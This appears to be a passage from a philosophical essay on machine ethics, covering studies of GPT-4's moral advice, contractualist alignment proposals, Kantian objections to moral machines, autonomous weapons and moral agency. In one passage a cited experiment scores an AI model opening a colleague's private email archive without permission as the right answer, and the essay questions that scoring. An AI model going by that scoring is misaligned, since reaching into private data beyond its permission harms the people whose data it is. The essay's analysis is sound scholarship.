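Caution is warranted because GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns during training, and the raters, who were members of the public, might have missed subtle errors or responded to style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises the objection about style against an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), in which 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing which came from GPT-4.

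Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas published after the model's release. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in his style. The raters included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, business students and members of the public. Those who rated pieces of advice separately found the two sources about equally useful. When raters had to choose between them, they picked the AI's advice 57 per cent of the time overall. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 experts made that comparison, so the figure could easily be due to chance.

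People favoured human advice more when they knew its source. In the main experiment, members of the public preferred a human adviser 72.6 per cent of the time before seeing any advice. When they saw both pieces of advice, they preferred the human's 53.2 per cent of the time with the sources labelled and 46.3 per cent without labels.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could write advice that thoughtful people accept. It is weak evidence about either theory, because nobody asked the model or Appiah to apply one. The ratings also depend on the disputed intuitions. If Singer is right, advice that most readers like could be wrong, and a utilitarian machine that gave correct advice might score badly. A defender of reflective equilibrium can take the ratings more seriously, but would still want to know whether readers kept their opinions after thinking about other cases.

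### Choosing a method by stakes and cost

Perhaps no single theory fits people's intuitions because people use several methods and switch between them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building machines that do the same. The machine would aim for the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Since such bargaining is usually impossible, the machine would approximate the agreement by following a rule, simulating a negotiation, asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act the same way, or calculating expected utility with agreed weights for each person's welfare. It should use a method that needs little computation in ordinary cases and a more demanding one when the stakes justify it.

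To score an agreement, the machine works out how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, then multiplies the gains together. This is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. With invented numbers for the home-care case, it could look like this:

| Agreement | Patient's gain | Son's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the son now | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
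| Urge her to see her doctor, and tell him only if she still refuses in a week | 4 | 4 | 8 | **16** |
| Never tell him | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A utilitarian adding up the gains would tell the son now. Multiplying the gains instead favours the compromise, because the product is low whenever somebody gains very little. Multiplying also avoids the old difficulty of finding a common unit for different people's welfare. If we measured the patient's gains in units ten times smaller, every product would be ten times larger and the options would stay in the same order.

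The machine then chooses the method *m* with the best expected result after subtracting its cost:

$$\max_{m}\; E\Big[\prod_{i} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big]$$

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method arrives at, Δ*u*ᵢ is person *i*'s gain from it, and *C* measures the computing, time or questions needed to reach it. If a rule would reach a product of 10 with a *C* of 1, and a simulated negotiation would reach 11 with a *C* of 4, the rule wins by 9 to 7 and the machine should follow it. But the old difficulty returns if a change in the patient's units multiplies the products by ten, because *C* stays the same and the negotiation now wins by 106 to 99. Someone therefore has to decide how much computing a unit of mutual benefit is worth.

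Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 cases about AI agents. In the easy cases, following the rule gave the right answer. In the hard cases, breaking the rule would slightly harm the person it protects but benefit everyone. In one hard case, an assistant could save a project by retrieving a work email from the private archive of a colleague who is unreachable but would share in a large bonus. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method wrote shorter answers than those simulating a negotiation, and were more accurate on the hard cases than those following rules.

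The accuracy figures need careful reading because the researchers set the correct answers by asking what would be mutually beneficial, so models told to look for mutual benefit could be expected to find them. Many people would think the assistant should leave Chloe's archive alone, but the experiment counts that answer as an error. For the negotiation, the researchers also told models to assume that their decision would not set a precedent. This is a strange assumption for software, since every copy of the assistant may reason the same way and open many archives. People who ask what would happen if everyone felt free to open such an archive would notice the problem.

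The proposal combines contractualism, which supplies the standard of rightness, with the claim that people switch between methods of judgement according to effort and stakes. Contractualism needs a defence like any other moral theory, while psychologists can test the claim about switching. Evidence for that claim doesn't support contractualism, since people might switch efficiently between methods and still reach unjust agreements. Levine and colleagues say that researchers with a different moral ideal could adapt the approach. A utilitarian could keep the same methods and replace the product with a sum, which would make the result much like Hare's two-level utilitarianism.

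This procedure is more promising for a machine than applying one theory to every case, but it still relies on the machine recognising what kind of case it has. The experiment's instructions were to negotiate only if a case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to follow a rule. Patients quite often stop taking their drugs and don't want their families to know, so an assistant with these instructions could reasonably classify the request as standard, apply the rule about keeping confidences, and never consider what the patient and her son would have agreed to.

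## Whether right verdicts are enough without acting for the right reasons

Suppose two home-care assistants keep the same patient's secret, one because she asked it to and the other because its maker found that discreet assistants sell better. If everything else turns out the same, an act utilitarian can't call one silence right and the other wrong. The utilitarian may still care about the reasons because they could affect later outcomes. An assistant that is discreet for the sake of sales might start talking if the market changed. A machine that always produced the best outcome would meet the consequentialist standard whatever its reasons, even if it had none.

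Kant distinguished acts that merely conform to duty from acts done *from* duty, which the agent does because the moral law requires them. He reserved a special value, moral worth, for acts done from duty. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep his customers breaks no duty, but his honesty has no moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* likewise classes deontology among the theories that assess our choices rather than what kind of people we are. So a machine could always act permissibly without ever doing anything of moral worth.

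To act from duty, an agent must also be autonomous, which for Kant means that its own reason gives it the law it follows. A will that takes its law from elsewhere, such as a desire or somebody's orders, is heteronomous. Sanwoolu divides this freedom into negative freedom, which is independence from outside causes, so that the agent could have done otherwise, and positive freedom, which is the ability to govern oneself by the moral law. She thinks AI systems have neither, because their design and training data determine what they do.

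### Tonkens's challenge

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens pointed out that people who wanted to program Kant's ethics had asked whether they could do it, but never whether Kant's ethics would let them. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, quotes and answers his argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A Kantian moral agent must be rational and free.
2. Machine ethicists want a robot that always acts ethically, not one that sometimes does.
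3. To get one, they would program it with rules that determine everything it does.
4. Such a robot is not free, so it is not a Kantian moral agent.
5. If they built a free robot instead, it would be an end in itself, with dignity and a claim to rights.
6. But they would be building it to serve people, which treats it merely as a means.
7. So anyone who tries to build a Kantian moral agent will either fail or breach Kantian ethics by succeeding.

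Tonkens illustrates the lack of freedom with a military robot that could not refuse a sound order to shoot, whereas a human soldier could refuse even if he shouldn't. Tonkens concludes that machine ethicists should look for another theory.

The first half of the argument assumes, as Tonkens acknowledges, that Kant did not think a will could be both determined and free. It also moves quickly from "programmed" to "unfree". Parents give children principles long before the children can assess them, but we don't conclude that adults who keep their promises are only obeying their parents. It matters more whether they now see for themselves why promises bind them. A robot that could never examine its rules would fail this test, but one that could examine them and reject the bad ones might pass.

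*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* reaches a conclusion similar to Tonkens's by a different argument. The paper argues that the moral law appears as an "ought" only to an agent that could break it, so a genuinely moral robot would have to be capable of acting immorally. Nobody could morally want to build such a robot, so what we want is a simulation. But Kant also described a "holy will", such as God's, which necessarily acts well and needs no oughts, and in *The Metaphysics of Morals* he denied that freedom consists in being able to choose against the law. If he was right, a robot's inability to do wrong would not in itself make it unfree. The problem is that this inability would come from its programmers' reasoning rather than its own.

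The second half of the argument does not require the robot to have feelings. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give moral standing even to a being without welfare, though he notes that on some plausible views only a conscious being could be autonomous.

It is less clear that building a free robot would wrong it. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan compare it with having children. We must not treat babies as slaves, but that is a reason to treat them well, not to avoid having them. The comparison answers Tonkens only if the builders' purposes resemble those of decent parents. A couple who had a child solely to get an unpaid farmhand would be using the child merely as a means. A company that built free robots to sell to hospitals as assistants would be doing much the same, unless the robots could refuse the work. Formosa and Ryan add that it might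 be better for free machines to exist in a world that enslaves them than not to exist at all. A consequentialist could take that into account, but a Kantian objects to enslaving them whatever the overall consequences.

None of this is a reason against building a machine that simply applies a principle. In one of Formosa and Ryan's examples, a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, because it is programmed to maximise happiness. Putting the car to work doesn't wrong it, even if one can object to the principle.

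### Free machines or well-behaved ones

White agrees that a real Kantian agent must sometimes be able to act wrongly, and that the robots most engineers have in mind are tools. He objects to Ronald Arkin's term "moral governor" for software that keeps a weapon within preset rules, because an agent that needs such a governor is not governing itself. Tonkens concludes that Kantian ethics forbids us to build free machines, but White argues that it requires us to build them and give them rights. He starts from the history of the word "autonomous", which the Greeks applied to cities that made their own laws. In his view, a person is someone who has a part in a community's shared life, and a properly built robot could have such a part.

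If free robots were members of the community, people might work with them without using them merely as means. But the robots' freedom would also remove most of the reasons for buying one. A free home-care assistant might decide that the son had a right to know about his mother's drug, or that it preferred to do something other than care work. Even if people have a duty to respect free beings, it isn't obvious that they have a duty to create them.

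Talbot and others argue that deontology, unlike consequentialism, applies only to moral agents, so nobody should hold AI to its standards. In reply, Sanwoolu agrees that machines deserve no blame. If a bank's software overpays a customer, it has malfunctioned, not behaved immorally. But a child whose parents forbid lying may tell the truth without understanding why lying is wrong, and the child's conduct still conforms to the principle. Sanwoolu wants machines to act within Kant's principles in the same way, without being accountable to them.

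Her proposal suits perfect duties. A false promise is wrong whatever the motive, so a machine that never makes one fully complies with the duty. Imperfect duties are harder because they require adopting an end, and an assistant with no ends of its own can only act as someone with that end would. The patient may not mind, but a Kantian could not say the assistant had fulfilled the duty.

The universal law test also depends on what an agent can will. If the assistant has no will, the maxim being tested must belong to someone else, most naturally the people who built or installed it. The machine then works out what their duty allows, much as a tax program works out what its user owes. This is still a way of applying Kant's theory, and perhaps the only way open to a machine that isn't free.

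However, a machine that follows Kant's rules may still be unsafe. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that moral alignment, or equipping AI systems with suitable ethical rules, is less closely tied to safe behaviour than many people hope. If so, a developer would have to test for safety separately.

### The soldier who kills for the wrong reasons

Purves and colleagues argue that nobody can codify moral judgement, but their second argument against autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons never chose a wrong target. To act for a reason, an agent has to take some consideration as a reason. On Scanlon's account, this involves an attitude much like a belief that the consideration counts in favour of the act. On another account, the consideration has to strike the agent as salient. Purves and colleagues hold that a machine can have neither attitude,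 so a weapon that kills an enemy combatant doesn't kill him because he is a combatant, or for any other reason.

To show why acting for the right reasons matters, Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and has always wanted to kill its members. When his country fights a just war against an army drawn from that group, he enlists and kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill. Most of us think something is morally wrong here, even though all his targets are legitimate. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier, unmoved by moral reasons. A few such people will always get into armies, but Purves and colleagues think a policy of sending large numbers of them to war would be much worse, and they compare using autonomous weapons to that policy.

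The sociopath is a closer comparison to a machine than the racist soldier, because much of what disturbs us about the soldier is his contempt for the people he shoots, and a machine has no contempt. Yet a landslide also kills without reasons, and nobody thinks it does wrong. The weapon differs from the landslide because a commander chose to give it the decision, possibly for excellent reasons, such as sparing civilians. Purves and colleagues could answer that those are reasons for deploying the weapon, and that nobody has a reason for killing the particular man it kills.

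Purves and colleagues concede that the objection can be outweighed. If autonomous weapons made far fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers do, using them might be right overall. They apply the same reasoning to landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill, but not for the right reasons, so it would face an objection that the ordinary mine does not. They accept this, and say that the objection has to be weighed against the civilians the smarter mine would spare. Some readers will suspect that a theory is wrong if it implies that there is anything regrettable about the smarter mine.

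A consequentialist can reject the argument by denying that a killer's motives make a permissible killing worse. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns which decisions people should hand over to machines, and it assumes that the machine might reach the right verdicts. The argument is strongest for killing. Telling a son about a missed pill matters much less, so a modest gain in reliability might outweigh the objection there.

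### Agency without consciousness

Whether a machine could act for reasons may depend on whether doing so requires phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that it doesn't. She defines a moral agent roughly as a being that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, and looks for an ability that moral agents need and only conscious beings could have.

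Intentional action requires beliefs and desires, but these need not feel like anything. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and act on that belief by packing her passport for Zurich, without any experience of believing it. A moral agent needs concepts such as pain, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, and that causing pain is bad, without having felt any. It must notice morally relevant facts, count them for or against an act, and decide differently when they change. It must also understand why an act is wrong. Semler connects this understanding with abilities such as explaining the reason in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but new case.

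The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to grasp why hurting people matters, even if it needn't have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Her example is not strong enough, because everyone who understands this has felt pain. She acknowledges the difficulty and admits that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she reasonably asks Purves and colleagues why moral judgement might need conscious experience, since they suggest this without explaining it.

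As she notes, Kantians give her some support because they hold that following the moral law should not depend on how we feel. But her account doesn't require freedom in Kant's sense, so an agent could meet all her conditions and still be unfree in Tonkens's view.

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), Semler argues that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems have no beliefs or desires, and so cannot act intentionally. She does not claim that today's machines are moral agents. She finished the thesis in January 2025, and developers have since released much more capable systems. Her verdict might need revisiting under one family of theories she considers, on which whether something has beliefs depends on its patterns of behaviour.

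Semler also concludes that delegating moral decisions to such systems is wrong even if their outputs are accurate, because this turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. But it is hard to say which events should be actions. Nobody minds that a locked dispenser, rather than a person, withholds a second dose, but a defendant awaiting sentence plausibly has a claim to a decision from somebody who can answer for it. Semler says that anyone who objects to robot judges must explain what is special about sentencing, and cannot just point out that the judge isn't conscious. In the home-care case, reminding the patient about her drug seems to need no moral agent, but overriding her request for secrecy might, which would be a reason for the assistant to refer that decision to a nurse.

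### The life behind the advice

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) starts with a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

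Sparrow expects us to find it shallow of Adam to rely on an app for a moral decision, though there is nothing shallow about using an app to work out mortgage interest or trusting a good mechanic about an engine. His explanation is that anybody could do the sum for you, whereas a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for what he himself did, however good the app was.

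The weight of moral advice also depends on who gives it. A friend who once had to make the same decision about her own father can help Adam in a way that the same words printed on a tea towel could not, because she speaks from her own life. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that a machine has no such life and lacks the kind of face and body that would let us tell real remorse from a show of it. He concludes that a machine can have no moral authority, and that it cannot be ethical because none of its decisions is a decision *for it*.

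But Adam seems shallow partly because he obeys without thinking. He would be just as shallow if he rang a wise friend and did as she said. He would seem much less shallow if he read the app's reasons, questioned them and made up his own mind. Sparrow allows something like this when he says that a machine could advise us the way a book does. Readers in Meincke and colleagues' study found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's, but they were not deciding whether to let a parent die. Sparrow could say that the adviser's authority matters most to people facing that kind of decision.

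Sparrow also accepts that anyone can explain expected utility and how to calculate it, and that the explanation is equally valuable whoever gives it. His argument therefore allows that a machine could apply consequentialist or Kantian ethics, but he denies that applying a theory amounts to facing a moral decision.

If Sparrow is right, people still make the decision. When the home-care assistant tells the son, its designers or users have in effect told him, and Sparrow holds them responsible even in situations they could not have anticipated. He thinks this can be a strong reason not to use the machine when the stakes are high enough.
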